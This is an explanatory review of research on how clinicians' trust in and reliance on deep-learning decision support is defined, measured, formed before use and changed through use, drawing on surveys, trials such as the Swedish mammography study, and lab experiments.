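# How clinicians' trust in deep-learning decision support changes with use

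## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how are they measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Older systems apply rules written by people, such as showing a warning when someone prescribes a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. Many newer ones use deep learning, in which a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) learns from past cases to link an input such as a scan to an answer such as a diagnosis. These systems now read images, predict which hospital patients will deteriorate and comment on treatment plans. They are often right but sometimes wrong, so the benefit to patients depends on whether clinicians follow the good advice and reject the bad. Whether clinicians do this, and whether they get better or worse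 at it as they use a system, is a question about both their attitudes and their behaviour, which don't match more often than one might expect.

A radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a long-standing cough. The software passes the image's brightness values through many layers of arithmetic and displays a score, say 82 out of 100 for a lung nodule, with a coloured patch over the suspicious area. The radiologist must now decide whether to order a CT scan. The software calculates the score using millions of learned numbers, not a chain of findings (irregular edge, upper lobe, absent last year) that the radiologist could review and dispute. Specialists can probe such networks in the laboratory, but this is not part of routine clinical work. The coloured patch is an explanation in the researchers' broad sense of anything on the screen meant to show why the system gave its advice,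 but it marks only a location and doesn't show what about that location raised the score.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) distinguish such systems from older decision support by this opacity and by their complexity. They reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, of which 29 used images or video and 26 used deep learning, so the X-ray example is typical.

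### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose examples are autopilots, ships and paper mills, Lee and See argue that trust helps people decide when to use a machine that is too complex for them to understand fully. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A radiologist would hardly need to trust diagnostic software if a quick and harmless test could settle every suspected nodule, because little would then be uncertain or at risk.

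Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (how well the machine has done), process (whether its way of working suits the task) and purpose (whether it is being used as its designers intended). Clinicians can see least of a deep network's process, so they base their trust mainly on its track record and the word of whoever approved the software. Lee and See also cite research on trust between people, according to which trust is fairly stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one. This gives some reason to expect clinicians' trust in opaque systems to fluctuate.

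In their 2015 review *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir drew on 127 studies of people working with automated systems and divided trust into three kinds by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, which a radiologist has before the software arrives. Situational trust depends on workload, the difficulty of the case and the radiologist's confidence in their own reading. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the particular system, such as accuracy figures from a training session or a tumour it missed. Use can change learned trust far more easily than dispositional trust, so research on how trust changes with use is mainly about learned trust.

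Reliance is what a person does with the advice, whether they follow, adapt, ignore or reject it. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A radiologist may trust the software but skip it because forty films are waiting and the viewer is slow to load. Another may have little trust in it but still order the CT it recommends, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless scan. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

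People's stated willingness to rely on a system is loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about their willingness to rely on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the advice.

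### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate distrust with operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

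Trust can be about right overall and still be too coarse to be of much use. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. A radiologist who trusts a product with 95% accuracy and one with 70% accuracy about equally has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to particular functions and times. A nodule detector might do well in the open lung and badly behind the heart, or get worse after the hospital changes its scanner. A radiologist with one fixed level of trust in the detector would misjudge it in both situations.

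Clinicians treat patients one at a time, so researchers have moved towards a stricter standard called appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of overreliance. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of both errors in medicine and add that underreliance, though less discussed, is more common in some settings.

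An example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows why the case-by-case standard is needed. Suppose a system is right in 70% of yes-or-no decisions and a person follows its advice 70% of the time. Because the two rates match, the person's reliance looks perfectly calibrated. But if they cannot tell good advice from bad and choose at random which advice to follow, they will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% if they had followed all of it.

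Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if a system's errors follow no pattern a person could learn to recognise, nobody can tell its good advice from its bad. The most accurate policy is then to follow the system always or never, depending on whether the system or the person is more accurate on average. Appropriate reliance is therefore a sensible goal only where clinicians can spot signs of at least some errors.

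### What the usual measures miss

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask clinicians. A single question ("how far do you trust this system?", on a scale from 1 to 7) takes only seconds, so a researcher can repeat it every few cases. The measure is crude, though, because a radiologist who thinks the software is accurate but resents how the hospital introduced it has to express both views in one number.

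Some scales measure trust with several items instead of one. Schemmer and colleagues used four, including whether the system gives reliable support and whether it keeps the person's best interests in mind, and people's answers to the four were consistent with one another. A longer scale is more dependable than a single item but more tedious to repeat, which is a reason to leave it to the end of a study.

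Both kinds of questionnaire record what people report about themselves, and their behaviour can change even when those reports don't. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people on an online platform, not clinicians, to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an older kind of machine-learning model. For half of them, the words that most influenced the model's prediction were also highlighted. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 with the highlighting and 4.45 without. Yet when their own first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, people who saw the highlighting switched to the advice in 39% of cases, compared with 30% for the others.

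Many researchers therefore measure behaviour instead, most often by the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. A high rate may reflect heavy reliance or none at all, because two competent readers of the same X-rays will agree on most of them without consulting each other. If the radiologist would have spotted the nodule with the software switched off, the final decision matches the advice but doesn't depend on it. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the advice was correct. In the example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a person who follows 7 out of 10 recommendations from a system that is right 7 times out of 10 can make anywhere from 4 to 10 correct decisions, depending on which 7 they follow.

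To avoid the overlap, researchers record the clinician's answer before and after they see the advice. A switch towards the advice is good evidence that the advice had an effect, although some clinicians might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. For a quantity such as a drug dose, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the clinician moves. A doctor who first chose 10 mg, saw a recommendation of 20 mg and settled on 15 mg has a weight of advice of one half. But a raw switching rate does not distinguish between switches from wrong to right and switches from right to wrong.

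Asking clinicians for a first answer also changes the behaviour being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people don't make their own judgement before seeing the advice, and that they may stick to an answer once they have given it. Clinicians in a study that asks for first answers could therefore rely on the advice less than they would at work.

The override rate, the share of recommendations or alerts that clinicians reject, is the natural measure for a hospital that has computer logs but isn't running an experiment. It is the complement of the agreement rate and has the same faults. A high override rate might mean that clinicians are ignoring a good system, or equally that they are coping sensibly with a bad one. The only way to tell is to find out afterwards which alerts were correct.

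Much of the evidence on clinicians comes from these weaker measures. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 18 studies recorded what clinicians did. Of these, 8 measured agreement with the advice and 7 measured whether clinicians changed their answer. Only 2 looked specifically at agreement with wrong advice.

### Two ratios in place of one rate

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a remedy that others have since adopted. They keep only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct. They then count separately how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep a correct first answer.

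- Relative AI reliance: of the cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person stays with their own answer.

Someone who follows all correct advice and rejects all incorrect advice would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who follows every piece of advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who follows none scores the reverse.

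In an invented example, a group of radiologists decides whether each of 200 X-rays shows a nodule, first alone and then with AI advice. In 140 cases the advice matches their first answer (both are right in 130 and wrong in 10), and they keep that answer. In 40 cases they are wrong and the advice is correct. They switch in 30 of these, so relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 75%. In the remaining 20 cases they are right and the advice is wrong. They keep their answer in 12 of these, so relative self-reliance is 12/20 = 60%.

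The radiologists' accuracy rises from 150 correct answers to 172, or from 75% to 86%. This is an improvement on average, but for 8 patients the radiologists followed the software's advice and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the comparison below, they are group B, and two other imaginary groups start from the same first answers and get the same advice.

| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with advice | Final accuracy |
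|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38/40 = 95% | 4/20 = 20% | 97% | 86% |
| B | 30/40 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% | 89% | 86% |
| C | 22/40 = 55% | 20/20 = 100% | 81% | 86% |

Final accuracy is the same in all three groups, although group A abandons 16 correct answers and group C abandons none. In a study that reported only accuracy, these two groups would appear equally good at using the software. The agreement column is also of little help, because the radiologists' first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice, matched it in 70% of cases.

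Real physicians can show the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians, who scored 64.3% on relative AI reliance and 64.6% on relative self-reliance. Their average accuracy rose even though they abandoned 23 correct answers. The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that contained example cases were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

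A single score that combines accepting correct advice with rejecting wrong advice hides the difference between the two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect.

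The ratios leave out every case in which the advice confirms the first answer, even though confirmation can be harmful. Earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people examine a system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The ratios also require a correct answer to score against. A biopsy may provide one for a nodule, but there may be none for a choice between two defensible treatments.

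When both clinician and system are good, cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice are scarce, so estimates based on them are imprecise. The invented study had 20 such cases in 200, and a 95% confidence interval around 12 out of 20 runs from roughly 36% to 81%. Researchers can get more of these cases by planting extra errors. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, picked their hotel reviews so that a model with 86% accuracy was wrong half the time. But participants then get much worse advice than the real system would give, and where they can notice the errors, this may well change how they treat the advice.

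Studies also define overreliance differently, which matters when comparing their results. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this in their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. On the older definition, a person overrelies whenever their final answer matches wrong advice, even if they had made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues count only people who gave up a correct answer. For the same decisions, Group B's overreliance rate is 60% (18 of 30 cases) on the older definition and 40% (8 of 20) on the newer one. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices or online workers, so nearly all of this measurement concerns lay people.

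### Why one questionnaire cannot show a change

A single trust score doesn't show how trust has changed. Suppose two radiologists both score 5 out of 7 on a trust scale after three months with the nodule detector. One began at 3 and came to trust it more. The other began at 6, dropped to 2 after it missed a tumour, and has since regained some trust. Adding a questionnaire at the start would separate these two, but it would still miss someone whose trust rose and then fell back to its starting level. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) saw this pattern in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, when they repeated one trust question during a task with university students and staff.

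Reliance is harder to follow over time than trust, because few cases reveal it and dividing them into periods leaves even fewer in each. If the 200 X-rays are split into four successive blocks, each block has about five in which the radiologists are right and the advice is wrong. One decision either way then moves relative self-reliance by 20 percentage points, so a real decline could be mistaken for noise, or the reverse. A convincing study needs many cases per clinician, a correct answer for each case, and clinicians willing to record a first opinion every time. Few studies have come close to meeting these requirements. Of the 45 clinician studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 5 measured attitudes, actions and performance together, 2 took place in real clinical settings, and only one examined change over time. That study lasted two weeks and tracked how closely clinicians kept to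 treatment guidelines.

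## What makes clinicians willing to trust a system before they know it?

Clinicians have views about a system before it gives them any advice. They may like or dislike AI in general, know that a respected colleague approves of the product, or worry about who will take the blame if the system is wrong. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, most of this initial trust is dispositional or situational, because clinicians have had little chance to learn about the particular system. Much of the evidence comes from asking clinicians what they would be willing to do, and fewer studies record what they did with the advice.

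### How sick the patient is

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025, most of them from intensive care or emergency departments. Three in five had never used AI in their clinical work. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% expressed trust in AI recommendations, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% each for a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient whose problem was still unclear. Strong distrust rose from 2% for the stable patient to 12% for the intensive care patient. Chance could easily explain the small differences among the three less stable patients, but not the gap between them and the stable one.

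Respondents answered questions about AI in general, with no particular product, accuracy figure or real patient to consider, so these percentages measure only stated willingness. Earlier experience with AI made no detectable difference to their trust in it for stable patients, but the survey had so few respondents that it could have missed a large effect in either direction.

Five of the clinicians also talked through a case of septic shock. They were sceptical about AI for the routine first steps, such as initial fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure. This partly reversed the pattern, which seems reasonable, of trusting a machine less when a mistake could kill someone within the hour. Five people are too few to settle much, but their answers suggest that severity involves two opposing considerations, how much harm an error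 would do and how much the clinician needs help. A doctor following a familiar protocol has little to gain from advice, even when the patient is very sick.

### Local evidence and colleagues' word

Clinicians who are asked what would make them trust a system mostly name conditions. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals at eight institutions. The participants' trust depended on transparency, validation with local patients, their institution's endorsement and clear rules about who is responsible for mistakes. They were particularly concerned about systems that sound certain when they are wrong. The study was open to people who had never used such a system, so some of these views are about tools they could only imagine.

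Clinicians have a good technical reason to ask for local evidence. A deep network learns from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and another hospital may have different patients, scanners and record-keeping habits. A published accuracy figure is therefore weaker evidence of how well the network will work there than it seems. Some of the Emory interviewees had the same worry about their own records, and an emergency physician complained that many recorded vital signs were garbage.

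In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) came closer to real use by interviewing psychologists at a Danish online clinic while the psychologists tried out a model on invented patient records. The model estimates which of four treatments, such as those for depression or social phobia, suits a patient. The psychologists first tried to make sense of its output, then considered what could go wrong, and only then decided whether they would rely on it. They would do so only for low-risk work, such as screening before the clinical interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted to keep receiving evaluation data after the system was in place.

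Colleagues matter too, at least by clinicians' own account. Darla and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians, who consistently preferred to learn a new system from "super users", colleagues with extra training who can answer questions on the ward. Several remembered earlier software that came with little or no explanation. Among the 22 survey respondents who had used AI at work, 12 cited insufficient training as a barrier and 12 cited lack of trust in the recommendations.

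Experiments on these influences are scarce. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, one study found that clinicians trusted a system more after seeing figures on its performance, while another found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust. This fits the interviewees' request for evidence about the specific system they were being offered, but one study of each kind is weak support. Interviews can't show whether a super user's recommendation affects what colleagues do with the system's advice.

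### Attitudes, confidence and seniority

General attitudes to AI appear to affect how clinicians behave. Jackson and colleagues concluded that clinicians' prior views influenced whether they accepted advice in 10 of the 11 studies that examined this. The studies measured quite different things, including trust in technology and confidence in one's own ability, so this is a broad tendency rather than a single well-measured effect. None of them tested whether prior attitudes made the final decisions more or less accurate.

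Confidence in their own judgement makes clinicians less willing to trust a system. In two of the reviewed studies, clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch when the system disagreed. In another, more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. This is useful if the confidence is deserved, but a doctor who is confidently wrong will also resist a correct recommendation.

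Seniority has attracted the most research. Of the five studies in the review that compared attitudes, four found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful than non-experts did, and the fifth found no relationship. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Experts followed the advice less often in five studies, and another five found no clear relationship. Age is distinct from seniority and can show the opposite pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (2026), a survey of attitudes, found that stated acceptance tended to rise with age, perhaps because the online questionnaire mainly reached older people who were comfortable with computers.

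Senior doctors' reluctance to accept a system's answer can lead to errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), ear specialists and trainees diagnosed images from inside the ear canal before and after they saw a deep-learning system's answer. The system's answer differed from the first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Professors accepted it in 65.8% of these disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. The system was very accurate on these images, and clinicians who accepted its answer were correct 95.9% of the time. When professors rejected it, they were correct in only 11 of 26 cases. Junior residents were correct in 8 of 48, so the professors had somewhat better grounds for rejecting the system's answer.

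Seniority appears more valuable when the advice is wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians kept their diagnostic accuracy when an AI system gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students were more likely to defer to it. The two results are compatible, because someone who is generally slow to accept advice will do well in a study with many planted errors and badly in one where the system is nearly always right. A professor who rejected a third of all contrary advice at random would reject more wrong advice than a resident who rejected a fifth, without being any better at recognising it.

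Jackson and colleagues note that trust can look well calibrated across a profession, because the experts with the least to gain from a system also trust it least. But individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will catch a system's errors merely because they are sceptical of it.

### Does the label "AI" lower trust?

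The most direct way to test whether the source of advice affects clinicians' trust is to give them identical advice and vary only the stated source. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians accepted advice more often when told that it came from a person. The stated source therefore affected their behaviour, but both studies tested older systems or only the idea of them.

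Other findings are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians read psychological advice without knowing whether an expert or AI had written it. They guessed the source at about chance level, but gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This may reflect prejudice against AI, or clinicians may have guessed "expert" whenever they liked the advice. Eight of 11 clinicians at Emory preferred a mock alert that didn't mention AI, but the alternatives also differed in other ways, and some interviewees were tired of the term.

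The named source of health advice had a small effect on how people judged it in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a survey experiment that was not restricted to clinicians. Participants read advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In one part of the experiment, the named source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% in whether they thought someone should take it.

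A screening trial with real patients provides evidence that clinicians discount AI. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), analysed the mammograms of 54,991 women who attended breast screening in Sweden between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The last column below is calculated from the trial's counts.

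| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

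A flag from one radiologist was about three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag from the AI, yet a far smaller share of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag had cancer. The gap remained when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 13% of women recalled after an AI flag alone had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag.

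These percentages don't prove that the radiologists should have recalled more women because the AI flagged them. If the radiologists recalled only the women with the most suspicious AI flags, they would find cancer in a large share of them even if all the other flags were false alarms. The comparison between the two groups with two flags is stronger evidence. For the group flagged by both radiologists to have had as much cancer as the group flagged by the AI and one radiologist, about 52 of the 269 women in it who were not recalled would need to have had cancer. That is 19%, compared with 2.5% of the women in the same group who came back for tests. It is much more likely that the consensus discussions recalled fewer women from the group with more cancer, which is underreliance on the AI.

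It is less clear that distrust was the cause. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers point out that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already read it as normal. To recall the woman, the people in the consensus discussion had to overrule both radiologists because of something they might not be able to see themselves. When the results came out, the researchers were still waiting for data on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and would show how many cancers the discussions had dismissed.

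In a more recent randomised study, by contrast, internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, according to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a human specialist.

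Several differences between the studies could explain why the results differ. An internist can check a consultant's recommendation against the patient's history and what they know of the disease, and accept it because it makes sense. A mark on a mammogram is hard to assess if the radiologist sees nothing there. The Swedish radiologists were also weighing the AI against colleagues who had already disagreed with it, whereas someone who asks for a consultation usually wants help with an open question. The trial took place in 2021 and 2022, when clinicians had much less experience with capable AI.

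The evidence suggests that clinicians' trust depends less on whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person than on whether they can check it and whether it contradicts what they or their colleagues already think. A direct test would show radiologists the same marked mammogram and tell half of them that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI. The Swedish trial could not make this comparison, because the AI and the radiologists flagged different women.

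### Fear of blame

Clinicians also have to consider what will happen to them if the decision turns out badly. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said that physicians are responsible for their use of AI and should answer for any harm. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) notes that the same policy accepted that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

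Legal scholars had feared that this kind of responsibility would make doctors avoid AI, particularly when it recommends something unusual, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge such decisions. In 2023 and 2024 they gave a vignette to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the vignette, a doctor consults the hospital's AI system and gives a cancer patient either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The lay participants imagined themselves as jurors, and the physicians imagined themselves as the medical experts German courts rely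 on.

| AI advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. This is hardly surprising, since the doctor who rejected it departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice. The two middle rows show the effect of the AI's advice, because the doctor gave a nonstandard dose in both. American adults and German physicians judged this more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, while German adults saw practically no difference.

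When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice earned similar ratings in every group, though the test could only rule out differences larger than half a standard deviation. The ratings showed no sign of the penalty that the scholars had predicted for following unusual AI advice.

Mock-jury research in radiology supports the same conclusion. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated trials in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the lung cancer, in both cases more often than when the AI had missed it too. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when told the AI's error rate, presumably because they could see why a careful doctor might dismiss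 one of its flags.

This pushes radiologists to follow the AI's flags, because overruling a correct one can end in a lawsuit, while following a false one usually leads only to an unnecessary scan. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research, fears that doctors will order more unnecessary scans to protect themselves. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

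All of this research measures how other people judge doctors, not whether doctors change their decisions as a result. The Swedish radiologists don't seem to have been afraid to overrule the AI, since in consensus discussions they dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. But they decided jointly in a research trial, and a radiologist who reads alone in a country with frequent malpractice suits may act differently.

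## How does trust change as people work with an intelligent system?

Once clinicians start using a system, they can judge it by its results as well as its reputation, and their learned trust may shift with every case. Researchers have rarely tracked these shifts in clinicians. The detailed evidence comes from students, university staff, IT professionals and online workers, who did tasks such as checking drinking glasses or labelling interview transcripts.

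### An hour with a text-coding assistant

Holliday and colleagues asked 15 postgraduate students and university staff to code an interview transcript, which means labelling each segment with a category for later analysis. Each person labelled three segments by hand. An assistant called AutoCoder then labelled the rest, and the person accepted or corrected its labels. One group also saw an explanation of each label, which pointed to words, combinations of words or punctuation in the segment. The other group saw no explanations.

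The task took 60 to 90 minutes. At regular intervals, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AutoCoder to help with the remaining segments. They gave the first rating before AutoCoder had labelled anything. They also thought aloud throughout, so the researchers could connect changes in the ratings to reasons.

Among participants who saw explanations, trust started low, peaked in the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level. One of them, who had been fairly confident at the start, decided halfway through that AutoCoder was "really, really getting there". After seeing more bad labels, he said he had been too optimistic. Among participants who saw no explanations, trust was highest before AutoCoder had done anything and declined from there. They complained less about wrong labels than about being unable to find a pattern in them. One accepted that the software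 would make mistakes but objected, "I don't know how it's doing it."

In Lee and See's terms, the people who received explanations judged the software on its performance, while the others still focused on its process. Explanations may therefore change what people base their trust on, even when average trust stays the same.

This study is too small to support strong conclusions. Holliday and colleagues described only four participants in detail, two from each group. They chose these four because their spoken comments were the most informative, and considered them typical of their groups. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups, though with 15 people only a very large difference would have shown up. They also did not report how accurate AutoCoder was at each stage, so the late fall in trust could have been a sensible response to worse labels or an overreaction to a few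 bad ones.

### Trust moves towards accuracy

To find out whether trust moves in the right direction, researchers have to control how often the system is right. *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016) did this with a simulated quality monitor in a drinking-glass factory. A red lamp lit up when the monitor judged a glass to be faulty. Participants could not see the glass, so they had only the lamp to help them decide whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then saw the glass and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

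Each of the 22 participants, all students or IT professionals, worked with four monitors for 30 glasses each. The first monitor was always right. The other three, which were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, came in random order. The researchers excluded one person who gave only extreme ratings, and rescaled everyone else's ratings so that each person's lowest was 0 and highest was 1.

Average trust in the perfect monitor reached 1 after 13 glasses and stayed there. Trust in the 90% accurate monitor levelled off at a high value from about the 19th glass, and trust in the 80% monitor rose slightly in the second half. Trust in the 70% monitor began to fall within the first ten glasses and ended at about 0.33. By the end, average trust was higher for more accurate monitors.

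In 2019, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues repeated the task with 30 people and seven monitors that were 30% to 90% accurate (*Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*). After five glasses, average trust already lined up with accuracy, and by about the 25th glass it had stopped changing detectably. Trust rose for monitors that were more than 70% accurate and fell for those below 70%. Participants' estimates of each monitor's accuracy were close for the three best monitors but more than 10 percentage points off for the three worst.

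A hospital could not use the 70% figure as a threshold for a product, because the rescaled ratings are relative to the other monitors each person met. In the 2016 experiment, the 70% monitor was the worst of four and came after a perfect one, and trust in it collapsed. In 2019, it was the third best of seven and was at the boundary between rising and falling trust. How accurate a monitor needs to be also depends on how well people would do without it. Someone who cannot see the glass is guessing, so a monitor that is right 70% of the time helps. A radiologist who reads 90% of films correctly may get little from a system that is right 80% of the time, unless it catches different mistakes.

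Reliance changed much less than trust. In 2016, participants trusted the 70%-accurate monitor less but still followed it in roughly nine cases out of ten. This was sensible, since they had no other information and always following it would have made them right 70% of the time.

People with very low trust did not use the lamp well. Among participants who gave the lowest trust rating in 2019, the share who followed the lamp fell from 80% in the first five glasses to 47% in the last five, close to a coin toss. When the lamp is right only 30% of the time, the best policy is to do the opposite of what it recommends, which would be right 70% of the time. Participants had noticed that the advice was bad but had not worked out what to do about it.

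Yu, Conway and colleagues, in *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), examined how trust changed from step to step. Their paper has the same design as the 2016 one, the same 21 analysed participants and an identical test statistic for final trust, so it is almost certainly a second analysis of the same data, not a replication. On the scale from 0 to 1, one wrong recommendation lowered trust by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three by 0.58. Correct recommendations had a smaller effect. Four in a row raised trust by 0.203 and five by 0.205, so the fifth added almost nothing.

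A failure also reduced trust less later in the session than at the start, which Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust. They divide the response to successes into a learning phase of about nine glasses, an adjustment phase up to about the 18th, and fine-tuning after that. They advise waiting until the last phase to measure trust in a new product. In that phase, trust ratings also correlated more strongly with behaviour. For the 90% monitor, trust and reliance were practically uncorrelated over the whole session (r = 0.06) but strongly correlated from about the 19th glass (r = 0.92).

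These results came from favorable conditions, because participants learned the right answer within seconds every time. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a nodule was cancer, or never find out, and so could need to read a very large number of X-rays to get as much feedback as participants got from twenty-five glasses.

### Sentencing advice, and more than one session

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. This is closer to professional work than checking an invisible glass, which takes no expertise or judgement. Each participant worked with either an accurate or an inaccurate model, whose explanations were either human-like or not. People trusted the accurate model more. Their stated trust in it increased over the 20 cases, but their behaviour showed only that trust did not decline. Human-like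 explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised trust in the accurate model.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, used the same kind of task and asked participants to propose a sentence before and after seeing the advice. The model's accuracy and participants' earlier experiences with it both affected how much they relied on it. Someone's response to the fifteenth piece of advice therefore depends partly on the previous fourteen, an effect that an experiment with a single decision cannot detect.

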